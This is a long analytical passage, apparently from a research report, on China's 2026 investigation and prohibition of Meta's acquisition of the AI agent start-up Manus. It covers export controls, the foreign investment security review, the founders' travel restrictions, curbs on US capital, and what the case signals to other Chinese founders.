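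Part of the complaint, according to Bao, was that Manus had not sought government approval to take its technology to Singapore, but he cited no document or official. eWeek reports that investigators were separately examining whether the sale had broken rules on reporting changes of ownership. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and did not mention whether either company had notified Beijing beforehand. The claim that neither did is plausible, given how quickly they agreed the deal, but unproven.

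### The ministry's statement of 8 January

Cui Fan, a trade law professor who advises MOFCOM, publicly called for an investigation within days of the announcement. On 8 January, a South China Morning Post reporter asked the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, about reports that it was reviewing the deal. China Daily's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) gives the official English account of his answer, and Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates the full exchange.

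He began by saying that the government supported cross-border business and technological cooperation that followed the law. He then reminded companies that four activities had to comply with Chinese rules: overseas investment, technology exports, cross-border data transfers, and cross-border mergers and acquisitions. Finally he said that the ministry and other departments would assess and investigate whether this purchase was consistent with three bodies of law:

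| Body of law | What officials would have to show |
|---|---|
| Export control | An item on China's lists of "dual-use" goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, went abroad without a licence |
| Technology import and export | A technology on a separate catalogue went abroad without a licence |
| Overseas investment | A Chinese company put money, shares or technology into the offshore group without the required filing or approval |

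Chambers combines the two lists and includes data transfers and mergers among the subjects of the investigation. The ministry's text keeps the lists separate, although in Chinese the list of laws ends with a word meaning roughly "and so on", which allowed for other laws. He accused nobody of a breach.

The list did not include the foreign investment security review, which the NDRC used to prohibit the deal in April. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the same day that regulators were looking at possible national security implications, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026).

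Merger control looked like the most ordinary route, but Bao thought it was unavailable because it required the companies to have some presence or revenue in China, and he believed neither had any. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer cited in Caixin Global's digest, thought regulators might still act if the purchase gave Meta influence over AI services in China.

Overseas investment rules gave Chinese officials a possible basis for a challenge because the Beijing and Singapore companies were linked. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, wrote that if Butterfly Effect had followed those rules, "Beijing's options seem limited". Bao's host also mentioned a report that officials might question Chinese citizens' shareholdings in unlisted foreign companies. Bao doubted this because a great many Chinese people own assets abroad.

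He expected the ministry to rely on technology export rules, as it had when it resisted a sale of TikTok. According to the Financial Times, the ministry was already considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta.

### How the technology export controls work

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish the catalogue of controlled technologies. The first part lists banned technologies, which range from refining rare earths to making Xuan paper, used for calligraphy. The second, much longer part lists restricted technologies, which need a licence.

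To get a licence, an exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who have up to 30 working days to examine the application together with science officials. The exporter may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party only after the commerce authorities approve the application, and the contract takes effect only once they issue the licence. Exporters of unlisted technology need no licence but must register the contract.

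If the purchase was itself an export of restricted technology, a deal agreed in about ten days could not have followed that timetable. But the code and the engineers had probably left China months earlier, so officials had more reason to examine the summer of 2025 than December.

Lawyers discussing Manus usually cite entry 086501X, "information processing technology", in China's export control catalogue. The X marks a restricted technology, and the first two digits mean that the entry dates from 2008. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), lists 18 control points for the entry, which define what it covers. Most concern the Chinese language, such as recognising handwritten characters, but two are broad enough to have come up in the Manus case.

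The 2020 control on interactive interfaces covered AI interfaces in general, including speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice wake-up and "interactive understanding". Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) describes a December 2022 draft that narrowed this to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages. The final text of December 2023 is slightly narrower and covers only technology specialised for those languages. Manus launched in English for customers abroad, and nothing published suggests that its interface was built specially for Chinese. Officials would have had a much easier case under the 2020 wording. Marina Zhang lists interactive interfaces among the controlled technologies without mentioning the language limit, which makes the control look wider than it is.

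**Personalised information push.** China added this item in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It has no language limit. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2023), in *因时而变*, explain that the technologies listed under it are successive steps in a single recommendation system:

1. The system learns the preferences of different kinds of user.
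2. It classifies the available content by its features.
3. It matches content to users who are likely to want it.
4. It watches what each user does now and adjusts the recommendations.
5. It spreads the calculations over many computers so that it can serve a large audience at once.

The item refers to continuous training on "massive data", which the catalogue does not define. 段 and colleagues take the phrase to mean that regulators care mostly about algorithms trained on large numbers of users. The list of steps also ends with "and so on", so officials could add to it.

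This describes TikTok's feed much better than it describes Manus. TikTok chooses videos for users without being asked, while Manus carries out users' instructions. An agent that remembers how a user likes reports laid out does learn a preference, and a determined official could build a case on that. The official would still have to explain what Manus was pushing to its users, and how it had trained on massive data when it had been open for only four months before the team left.

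### The argument over a breach

Jason Jia, a senior consultant at the law firm Zhong Lun, thought there was a violation. According to Caixin Global's digest, he argued that Manus used restricted technologies for personalised push and preference learning, and that the rules applied because the company moved to Singapore and transferred data across the border. He acknowledged that a breach would be hard to prove. Zhan Kai's view, raised during the move, was that Manus had technology of its own, including its methods for understanding a user's intent. Those methods sound much like "interactive understanding", one of the examples the ministry removed in 2023.

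Manus's defenders could reply, much as Benchmark's lawyers had, that the important technology came from other companies. The German broadcaster DW notes that Manus runs on Western models. The fine-tuned Qwen models are an exception, but Alibaba publishes Qwen for anyone to download, so only Manus's changes could have been secret.

The reply narrows the dispute but does not settle it, because the controls are not limited to large models. If Manus exported anything, it was the code that plans tasks and calls tools, the instructions written for the models, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen, and perhaps records of user behavior. Officials would have to match one of these to a control point. Bao considered the catalogue vague enough to cover Manus, while Chambers concludes that public material cannot show whether it does. Based on the catalogue's wording alone, the case for a breach looks weak.

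Officials would also have to identify an export, which China's regulations define as moving technology out of the country through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The definition covers sales of patents and trade secrets, as well as licences and technical services. It is easier to apply to a factory selling a process to a foreign buyer than to a start-up whose parent, staff and servers were in different countries.

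Suppose an engineer in Wuhan copied the program to a server in Singapore. If the Beijing company owned the code and the Singapore company received it, the transfer would look like an export, because a trade secret had crossed the border from one legal entity to another, even though both belonged to the same group. The agreement behind the transfer would matter more than the date of the copy.

But Manus reportedly kept its data on Western cloud servers outside China before the move. If its code was there too, engineers had been sending it out of China piece by piece whenever they saved their work, and there may have been no single transfer in 2025 that required a license. The Singapore company might have owned the code from the start, with the Beijing staff working as its contractors. Officials could then argue that the contract work was an export of technical services. The same argument would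 apply to many foreign companies with engineers in China, so Beijing has good reason to be careful with it.

Export rules are harder to apply to what engineers carry in their heads. More than 40 engineers moved to Singapore, taking their general skill in building agents with them. Chinese law does not treat an engineer's emigration as a technology export just because the engineer is skilled. But an engineer who rewrote a confidential method from memory for the Singapore company would have transferred the secret abroad without moving any files. The separate Export Control Law is stricter because it also covers Chinese citizens who supply controlled items to foreign organisations, but it would apply only if Manus's software were on the dual-use lists.

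Proof would have to come mostly from ordinary company records. Code repository logs would show who uploaded what and from where. Contracts and invoices between the Beijing and Singapore companies would show who owned the work, and Chinese software copyright registrations might name an earlier owner. Comparing the program before and after the move could show how much of it the engineers had written in China.

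By January 2026, many of these records were probably on foreign servers that Meta controlled. The Beijing companies could still supply some of the records, and so could the founders if officials could question them in person.

### What analysts expected in January

Several analysts thought the deal would go through. Bao gave it a 70% chance on 22 January. He argued that blocking it would discourage entrepreneurs and hurt a venture capital industry that Beijing was trying to revive, and that a fine would be enough of a warning. He thought the best result for Beijing would be some concession from Washington, but he doubted that President Trump cared whether Meta owned Manus. Geopolitechs also thought China might not penalise Manus, because the company seemed to have cut all its Chinese ties.

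Bao noticed how quickly Cui's article and the ministry's announcement had followed the sale, both within ten days. He suspected that officials felt they had to act but had not yet decided how. That would explain why the ministry named so many laws without alleging that any had been broken.

The inquiry still unsettled founders. The Information reported that it had raised doubts about a popular way of selling a company, and that some start-ups were responding by considering a move out of China or shifting part of their work to Singapore. If Beijing meant the open-ended investigation to keep companies in China, it was having the opposite effect on some of them.

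### The summons to Beijing

In March the NDRC called Xiao and Ji, who were both based in Singapore, to meetings in Beijing, and they went. According to eWeek's 26 March summary of a Financial Times story, officials questioned them about possible violations of the rules on foreign direct investment and then told them they could not leave China. They remained free to travel within the country. Other outlets' summaries of the Financial Times and Wall Street Journal stories do not mention a similar restriction on Zhang Tao, the third founder.

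In the Wall Street Journal's milder account, as relayed by Chambers, officials interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, but did not impose a formal exit ban. Under Chinese law, government departments can bar a citizen from leaving on national security grounds, and border officers enforce the ban. Someone who has only been advised to stay could in principle still leave.

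In practice the two founders had little choice but to follow the advice. They were Chinese citizens with a case pending before the agency that gave it, and the agency could presumably have sought a formal ban if they had ignored it. "Exit ban" fairly describes the effect, but nobody has published an order.

No Chinese authority confirmed the restriction either. When reporters asked about it on 2 April, MOFCOM said it was not aware of the situation. The reports concerned the NDRC, so this was not quite a denial. Chambers found no separate announcement from any regulator. The accounts of the summons and the travel restriction therefore come from two newspapers, which agree on the main facts but differ on how formal the restriction was. eWeek calls it the first time Beijing had used exit bans against executives in a deal with a major American technology company. That claim depends partly on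 counting the restriction as a ban.

The inquiries had also widened since January, when MOFCOM had spoken of technology leaving China and of Chinese investment abroad. The NDRC was now reportedly asking about foreign investment in China, which officials could examine without finding Manus's software in the export catalogue. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were still examining export rules and possible risks to user data.

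One of the Financial Times' sources said serious penalties for violations of this kind were rare. In the most extreme case, the source said, Beijing could try to reverse the purchase, but that would be "messy" because Meta had already begun to absorb Manus's software and its staff of about 100.

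## Beijing's response in April 2026: penalties considered, US money restricted, the sale prohibited

On 2 April 2026, a week after newspapers reported that the two founders could not leave China, MOFCOM's spokesman, He Yadong, answered another question about Manus. According to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), he said the government supported companies' cross-border business and technological cooperation if they complied with Chinese law and followed "due procedures". He had said much the same in January, but this time the official summary does not list the laws the purchase might have broken.

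Some commentators read a broader policy into the remark. In Asia Times, the consultant Minghao Sun called the nationality of technology, the idea that Marina Zhang also describes, a ministry "doctrine". Under this doctrine, companies could move their headquarters if their core technology, data and intellectual property stayed in China. Sun's example was ByteDance, which has used Singapore as a base for years without cutting its ties to China. Officials may well think this way, but the ministry's stated position on 2 April was only that companies had to follow the law.

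In mid-April, the Financial Times reported that China's National Security Commission, which President Xi Jinping leads, had called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*, which relays the story, adds that this assessment set off a review by several agencies under export, investment and competition laws. MOFCOM had already announced a joint investigation in January, so either the assessment came before that or it widened an inquiry already under way. No Chinese authority has published the assessment. If the report is right, the case had reached the top of the Chinese state, which would help explain why the outcome was much harsher than the fine some analysts had expected.

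A Bloomberg article of 29 April, carried by the Miami Herald as *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model ‘officially dead’*, described another possible source of the anger. People familiar with the matter said that Manus's departure in July 2025 had alarmed officials, who eventually accepted it on condition that the company keep close ties with China's technology industry. One source thought the sale to Meta might have ended that understanding. The speed of the sale also irritated Beijing.

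This differs from Yan's account, in which the move caused little alarm at first. It is also hard to reconcile with Manus deleting its Chinese social media accounts and blocking Chinese users that July. But if there was such an understanding, officials would have seen Meta's public promise to end all Chinese ownership and close the remaining Chinese operations as breaking it.

### Reported instructions on American capital

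On 24 April, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that agencies including the NDRC had told several private companies in recent weeks to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One unnamed person said Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer of language models, had received this guidance. Another said StepFun, a rival in Shanghai, had received similar instructions.

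The reported restriction on ByteDance covered secondary sales, in which an existing shareholder sells shares to a new one and the company receives nothing. Regulators did not want ByteDance to approve such sales to American investors without the government's permission. This would mainly affect shareholders who wanted to sell, because they would have fewer possible buyers. ByteDance itself may not need outside money, whereas Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, so a limit on new American money could directly affect its plans.

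Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to keep American investors from taking stakes in industries where national security is a priority. They also said the NDRC now led the investigation into the Manus sale, with MOFCOM taking part. Neither the two agencies nor the three companies answered Bloomberg's requests for comment.

These were reported instructions to particular companies, and no agency published a rule. A company that ignored them would not obviously have broken any law. But Moonshot and StepFun both had good reason to follow informal advice from a powerful ministry. Moonshot was considering a stock market listing and StepFun was preparing for one in Hong Kong, where Chinese companies need Beijing's clearance to list.

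Later accounts described the restriction in firmer terms than the first. Bloomberg opened its 24 April report by saying that regulators "plan to restrict" American investment, but five days later it referred to a decision to "bar" major companies from taking American capital without approval. An NDRC spokesperson responded to such reports on 22 May. MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026) paraphrases the spokesperson as saying that China supports technology companies' integration into global innovation networks and has never barred them from accepting foreign investment.

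That denial and Bloomberg's report could both be true. The companies were reportedly told to seek approval only for American money, which is narrower than a complete ban. Officials probably did tell several prominent companies to ask first, but there is no good evidence of a general prohibition.

Even an informal requirement would give founders a second government to deal with. When Benchmark invested in April 2025, its lawyers had to work out whether Washington allowed the deal. An American fund investing in Moonshot a year later would have to do the same, and Moonshot would apparently also need Beijing's approval. The American rules are awkward to apply, but they include published definitions and computing thresholds. Nobody outside the Chinese government could know which companies needed its approval or how officials would decide.

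### The curb on red-chip listings

Bloomberg linked the guidance to a second restriction, on red chips (companies registered abroad with mainly Chinese businesses) that wanted to list in Hong Kong. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) must clear their overseas listings under the 2023 filing rules.

Those rules still permit red-chip structures. Officials have changed how they apply the rules, according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). In March 2026 the CSRC confirmed publicly that it had asked some companies, in comments on their filings or through informal "one-to-one guidance", to dismantle their offshore structures before going ahead. It cited concerns about regulatory risk and about whether investors could see who really owned the companies.

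Only one red chip reportedly won clearance for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. Withers doesn't give the number of applications, and some companies may have held off applying once they learned what the CSRC wanted.

The alternative is an H-share listing, in which a company registered in mainland China sells its own shares in Hong Kong. To list this way, a red chip has to move its ownership and capital back into China, a process called onshoring. StepFun had started onshoring before a possible $500 million listing. Bloomberg's sources said the process could take months and have significant tax consequences.

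Onshoring also makes a sale like Manus's harder to arrange. A buyer can acquire a red chip by buying shares in its Cayman parent, without changing the registered owner of the Chinese company. Once investors hold shares in the mainland company directly, a foreign buyer has to acquire a Chinese company, and China's investment rules clearly apply.

The CSRC was already steering companies away from red chips in the first quarter, when the inquiry into the sale was only a few weeks old, so the Manus case probably did not start the policy. The sale may have given officials another reason to continue it.

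### The order of 27 April

On Monday 27 April, the NDRC published a one-sentence notice from the office that runs the foreign investment security review. According to Xinhua's English report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office decided, "in accordance with laws and regulations", to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and "ordered the parties involved to revoke the acquisition deal".

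The notice does not name Meta or any other company, and it mentions no particular law, technology or deadline. It also gives no reasons for the decision and does not describe how the office reached it. The next day a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the case. *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case* (Zhao, 2026) reports that spokesman Lin Jian referred the question to "the competent Chinese authorities" and added that China reviews foreign investment according to law.

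Meta had owned Manus since December, and Manus's website still described the company as "now part of Meta". The prohibition therefore mattered mostly because it came with an order requiring the parties to reverse the completed purchase. Many headlines called the decision a block, which wrongly suggests that the deal was still pending.

Meta replied the same day that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it anticipated "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta had used the same words in March, after the first reports that the founders could not leave China. The statement did not commit Meta to obeying or contesting the order, and it referred to an inquiry that had just ended in a prohibition. Manus did not respond to the Associated Press.

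The order came 17 days before President Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* gives the dates as 14 and 15 May. O'Melveny calls the timing "hardly accidental", but it is referring to the wider contest over AI and does not mention the visit. Beijing might have wanted leverage for the meeting, or might have wanted to finish an awkward case beforehand. Nothing official links the order to the meeting, and the investigation had been running since January, so the order could have come in late April anyway.

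### The penalties under consideration

Around the time of the order, the Financial Times reported possible penalties, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. *Managing new employment groups; NDRC wants Manus deal unwound; US-China AI discussion* (Bishop, 2026) quotes this account at length. The person said Beijing had told Meta and Manus to undo the deal completely, which meant returning the money, re-registering the company's ownership and ending Meta's use of Manus's algorithm. If they failed, Beijing might punish Meta and restrict its business connected with China, and individuals might face criminal charges.

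The Wall Street Journal published a similar but less specific report. According to a summary of it in The American Bazaar (2026), Chinese regulators had given the two companies a preliminary deadline of several weeks and had considered penalizing both if they could not fully rescind the deal. The summary does not specify the type of penalty or mention any individual.

The threat to Manus's executives comes from a single clause from one anonymous source, which refers to "individuals involved" without naming a person or an offence. Xiao and Ji were the most obvious candidates, since they were in China and could not leave, but the wording could also cover investors or advisers. Beijing would "possibly" pursue criminal charges, and only if the companies failed to undo the deal.

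The *China Bulletin* (2026), prepared by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, presents the same report as fact, stating that the NDRC "could impose penalties and even criminal charges". This makes the threat sound better established than it was and attributes the charges to a planning agency, which does not prosecute crimes.

No authority has announced a fine or criminal charge. In August, Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and returning to independent operation, which CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) also reported. The penalties depended on a failure to undo the sale, so the companies probably avoided them by complying. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, published after Manus's announcement, finds that the security review is the only legal measure China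 has confirmed using. The founders could not leave the country, but that restriction began before the order, and no authority has described it as a punishment.

### How the security review works

The review is based on the National Security Law of 2015 and the Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020. The detailed rules are in the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the review system.

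The Measures require investors to file before they carry out two kinds of investment. One is any investment in military and defence-related industries, or in areas around military facilities, however small the foreign stake. The other is an investment that gives a foreigner actual control of a business in certain "important" fields, including:

- agriculture, energy, resources and major equipment manufacturing
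- infrastructure and transport
- cultural products and financial services
- information technology and internet services
- "key technologies"

According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a guide by a Beijing lawyer at JunHe, a stake short of a majority counts as control if its votes can materially influence shareholder or board decisions. Any other means of materially influencing the target's business decisions, staff, finances or technology also counts.

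Benchmark's 2025 investment probably did not give it control of Manus. It took a board seat, and the whole $75 million round bought roughly 15% of the company, although Chinese officials could have argued that Benchmark had influence over the board. Meta clearly gained control because it bought the whole company, but by then the founders and core engineers had left China.

Once the parties file, the review can pass through three stages:

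| Stage | Time allowed | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review | 15 business days | Whether the investment needs a security review |
| General review | 30 business days | Whether to clear it or examine it further |
| Special review | 60 business days, longer in special circumstances | Whether to clear it, clear it with conditions or prohibit it |

A full review takes up to 105 business days before any extension. The preliminary stage alone takes three weeks, about twice as long as Meta and Manus took to reach their agreement, so a filing would probably have delayed the closing until January. About 70 working days passed between MOFCOM's statement of 8 January and the order, which would fit a review that had reached the special stage, but nobody has published the review's starting date.

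The rules contain no specific fine for failing to file. Zhou mentions sanctions affecting a company's official credit record. These would be a nuisance for a firm that needs Chinese permits but would matter less to Meta, whose platforms China blocks. Withers writes that most foreign investors and their advisers therefore saw little benefit in filing before closing a deal.

That view was reasonable as long as officials left completed deals alone, but the office can call in an unreported investment for review. If it prohibits a completed investment, Article 12 of the Measures requires the investor to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. An investor who doesn't file pays no fine but risks losing the whole purchase, possibly after spending months combining the two businesses. O'Melveny now suggests that companies in similar deals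 consider approaching the NDRC first.

Under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final, so the parties cannot seek administrative reconsideration or challenge it in court. Before a decision, under the Measures they can consult the office, change their plans, withdraw, or accept conditions that remove the security concern. Chambers infers that an outright prohibition usually follows failed discussions. The founders' meetings with the NDRC in March fit that pattern, but the notice does not disclose whether anyone discussed conditions.

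### Why officials chose this power

The other laws that officials had mentioned were less useful for undoing the sale. O'Melveny notes that export controls and data rules do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. The competition authority can review a merger that the companies did not have to report, but it needs evidence of harm to competition and must publish a reasoned decision. Such harm would have been hard to show for a small start-up that had shut out Chinese users. The security review required only a finding about national security, which the office did not have to publish.

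Lawyers have suggested reasons that the notice does not give. Zhou suggests that officials feared losing Chinese-developed AI technology, data and skilled engineers, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation. Withers lists three "red lines" that commentators treat as decisive, including the export control on personalised recommendation technology, and says that control "likely" covered Manus's software. That is doubtful, given the catalogue's wording. But the security review allowed officials to prohibit the sale without deciding whether anyone had broken an export rule.

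Before Manus, the office had not publicly blocked a foreign acquisition under the 2021 Measures. It may have discouraged others in private, and if a company withdrew during a review, there would be no published prohibition. Zhou sees similar thinking in older disputes over Coca-Cola's bid for the juice maker Huiyuan and the investment firm Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker Xugong. Those cases predate the present rules, and both targets were still plainly Chinese companies.

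### Whether the rules covered a sale in Singapore

The Foreign Investment Law covers investment activity within China, but Meta, an American company, bought a business whose headquarters and staff were in Singapore. The day after the order, Trivium China wrote in *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that "we don't yet know" how Beijing was claiming jurisdiction.

The argument for jurisdiction begins with the wording of the law, which covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly". The Measures also cover the purchase of a domestic company's shares or assets. A foreigner who buys an offshore parent also acquires the Chinese company it owns, even though no shares changed hands in China.

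Something like this may have happened with Manus. The group had owned Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, its research centre. If it still did in December, Meta indirectly acquired a Chinese business. Meta's promise to discontinue Manus's operations in China implies that some remained. The Wall Street Journal's report that Beijing wanted Manus's "Chinese assets" restored to their original state also suggests that officials had particular assets in mind.

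But this would justify only a modest intervention. By December the research centre had probably lost its engineers, and a business run from abroad owned the product. An order about what Meta had acquired in China could require it to give up the Chinese subsidiary, but it is harder to see why the same reasoning would require it to give up the Singapore company, its subscribers and its software.

Chambers therefore argues more broadly that officials could treat the departure and the sale as parts of one continuous process. Engineers employed by Chinese companies began the work in China, the same team took the same product to Singapore, and an American company ended up in control of a Chinese project. On this reading, the activity in China supplies the legal connection, and Meta's purchase only prompted the review. Zhou and O'Melveny similarly expect regulators to look at where a company's technology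 and people came from and to give little weight to where it is registered.

The main problem with this argument is its breadth. The law refers to investment within China, and that wording would exclude little if a product only had to have been developed there at some point. Nobody has explained how many years must pass, or how much of the code engineers must rewrite, before a product stops being Chinese. Chambers concedes that the boundary is blurred and that the decision does not identify the "precise statutory bridge" between Manus's Chinese origins and the review.

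Chambers and O'Melveny both find support in the word "project". They read the notice as prohibiting the acquisition of "the Manus project", a phrase broad enough to include technology and people as well as a company's shares. But the Chinese title is ambiguous. Xinhua's English version has "the Manus acquisition project", where the project is the deal itself. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) quotes a version without the word. Chinese regulators have long called foreign investments "projects", so the term may be routine administrative wording and is weak evidence of a new legal theory.

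A narrower argument fits the Measures better. Withers thinks the 2025 restructuring "very likely" moved intellectual property to the Singapore companies. If the Beijing company had owned Manus's code, that transfer gave a domestic company's assets to a foreign one, which is a type of transaction the Measures describe. Officials could then treat Meta's purchase as the second step of the same deal, but they would need records showing who owned the code. The published order concerns Meta's purchase and does not mention the transfer.

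Other governments also regulate deals between foreign companies, but usually with a clearer local connection. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because it found the deal would create or strengthen a dominant market position. The Commission had jurisdiction because the companies' sales, worldwide and in Europe, exceeded published thresholds. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations on the basis of ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, which had a business and users in the United States. Manus had no comparable market in China because it had blocked users there five months before the sale.

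On 13 April the State Council, China's cabinet, also issued regulations against what it considers the improper use of foreign laws outside their own territory. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, these let China exercise jurisdiction, to protect national security, over acts abroad that have an "appropriate connection" to the country. That phrase could fit the Manus sale more easily than "investment within China" does. But the foreign investment office issued the order, and nothing indicates that it relied on the new regulations. Trivium China expected Beijing to broaden the review to "unambiguously" cover such cases, which implies that the existing rules did not clearly do so.

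On the published evidence, China had a plausible claim over any Chinese companies and assets Meta acquired, but a much weaker claim over Manus as a whole. The law makes the decision final, so no Chinese court can settle the question.

Beijing could pressure the parties without help from a court in Singapore or California. Xiao and Ji were in China, and Bishop notes that Manus's executives probably had relatives there. Chinese investors who had profited from the sale also had reasons to cooperate. Meta depends on Chinese suppliers for its smart glasses, and Chinese companies buy advertising on its platforms to reach customers abroad. Restricting either would have hurt Chinese businesses too, but the advertising alone brought Meta $18 billion in 2024, about nine times the reported price of Manus.

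## The warning to other startups: how it was read and who changed course (March to June 2026)

Laila Khawaja, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Technologies, reads Beijing's measures against Manus as a warning to other start-ups not to copy its route out of China. Kam, who teaches at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, similarly argues in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (2026) that Beijing used its investment review to warn AI start-ups publicly against taking this route. Kam describes it as "offshore headquarters, US capital, global customers and exit from China".

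*How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'* (Forster and Kua, 2026) quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who called the practical reversal of the sale "a secondary issue". In this account, Beijing's objective was "to set a precedent" and remind entrepreneurs to get approval before taking sensitive know-how abroad. Semafor made the same point: "It's about the future Manuses." If this reading is right, the order could serve its purpose even if nobody managed to undo the sale completely.

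### Why one reversed sale matters to other founders

Manus was small for a company that attracted this much attention. It had about 100 employees and ran mainly on an American AI model. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, says in the Bloomberg article carried by the Miami Herald that Manus "may not be a strategic or critical technology for now". Ling expects that some later start-ups will have more sensitive technology and that the case will make them careful.

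Jenny Xiao of Leonis Capital, a San Francisco firm that invests in young AI companies, told Bloomberg that preparing companies for sale to American buyers had become "a full-fledged industry", and that Manus was the first to "actually pull it off". When Beijing ordered the Manus sale undone, founders and advisers working towards similar sales lost their only successful example.

It also mattered that officials acted four months after the sale closed. Sellers now have to allow for a reversal even after the buyer has paid, a risk most advisers had treated as small. If officials had stopped the sale in advance, founders would have learned to ask permission first.

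A rough calculation shows how much this could change a founder's decision. The figures are invented, apart from the $2 billion price. Suppose that if Beijing reverses the sale, the owners get back a company worth $1 billion, after a failed merger that has cost them $100 million. If *p* is the chance of a reversal, the expected value of the sale to all the owners together is:

(1 − *p*) × $2 billion + *p* × $0.9 billion

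Suppose a founder owns 20% of the company, every reversal comes with an exit ban, and the founder would pay $200 million to avoid a ban. The founder's expected value is then 20% of the sum above, minus *p* × $200 million.

| Chance of reversal | Expected value to all owners | Fall in value for an investor | Expected value to the founder | Fall in value for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 billion | none | $400 million | none |
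| 10% | $1.89 billion | 5.5% | $358 million | 10.5% |
| 30% | $1.67 billion | 16.5% | $274 million | 31.5% |
| 50% | $1.45 billion | 27.5% | $190 million | 52.5% |

In January, Linghao Bao of Trivium China gave the Manus deal a 70% chance of going through, which roughly matches the 30% row. At those odds, an investor might still think the sale worth trying.

A founder has more reason to hesitate than an investor. Suppose the same company would be worth $1.5 billion if it stayed independent in China. An investor who cared only about expected value would prefer the sale unless the chance of reversal was above 45%. The founder would stop preferring it at 24%, because only the founder risks an exit ban. Since founders usually decide whether a company moves, restricting two people's travel may deter more departures than the financial risk does.

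The calculation probably understates the founder's risk. Xiao and Ji were unable to leave China starting in March, a month before the order, so a founder could face the same restriction even if officials later approved the sale. Some founders would also refuse to put a price on that risk.

It may overstate the investor's risk, at least for a deal like this one. The New York Times' *The Split Between China and Silicon Valley Just Got Wider* (2026) reports that Meta had wired the money to Manus's shareholders and that Benchmark had passed its share to its funds' investors. A person familiar with the transaction thought recovering the money would be complicated and perhaps impossible. If sellers can keep the money, the buyer bears most of the loss. But future buyers will know this, and can hold back part of the price or refuse to close until Beijing approves.

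Founders could also be fined. Geopolitechs' *Is China’s technology export control really the only thing Manus should be* describes the penalties under China's foreign exchange rules, which require Chinese residents to register the offshore companies through which they hold their businesses. Moving money through an unregistered company can bring a fine of up to 30% of the transaction, or more in serious cases, even if no money enters or leaves China. A 30% fine on the imaginary founder's $400 million would be $120 million. No authority has accused Manus's founders of breaking these rules, but other founders who have neglected the paperwork now have a reason to check it.

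Founders may not respond as the arithmetic implies. *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* (Browne, 2026) places Xiao in a long line of Chinese founders who misread the government. In 2020 officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant, the financial company linked to Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma, after Ma criticised banking regulators. Two years later they forced the ride-hailing company Didi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Xiao sold to Meta despite having seen both cases. Founders who start risky companies may be unusually willing to believe that the next case will go better.

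### What Beijing may have wanted to stop

Trivium China thought Beijing was warning Chinese start-ups that moving abroad would not put them beyond its reach, and warning American investors to stay out of China's critical sectors, especially AI. Wendy Chang of MERICS, quoted by Forster and Kua, thought the signal was to China's "own tech leaders, more than to anybody else".

Chang's account fits the evidence better, because Beijing has little direct power over an American fund that has not yet invested. The reported instructions about American money went to Chinese companies such as Moonshot, and regulators could expect those companies to obey.

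Many American investors had also left before Beijing's warning. The New York Times, citing PitchBook data, reports that deals between Chinese companies and foreign investors fell by 73% between 2021 and 2024, and that their yearly value dropped from $54 billion to $7.8 billion. Linus Liang of the San Francisco venture firm Kyber Knight said his firm was already cautious about such investments before the Manus case. However, global investors had recently begun to look at China again after DeepSeek's success.

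Kam tries to work out what in the sale worried officials, and identifies four concerns:

- **Provenance.** Officials want to know where the early research took place, who built the product, and what data and infrastructure they used.
- **Control.** A buyer that absorbs an AI company gains control of its technical core as well as its shares.
- **Talent.** Founders and engineers carry knowledge with them when they move.
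- **Regulatory arbitrage.** A company can use a foreign headquarters and owner to make its Chinese connection less visible while its value still depends on work done in China.

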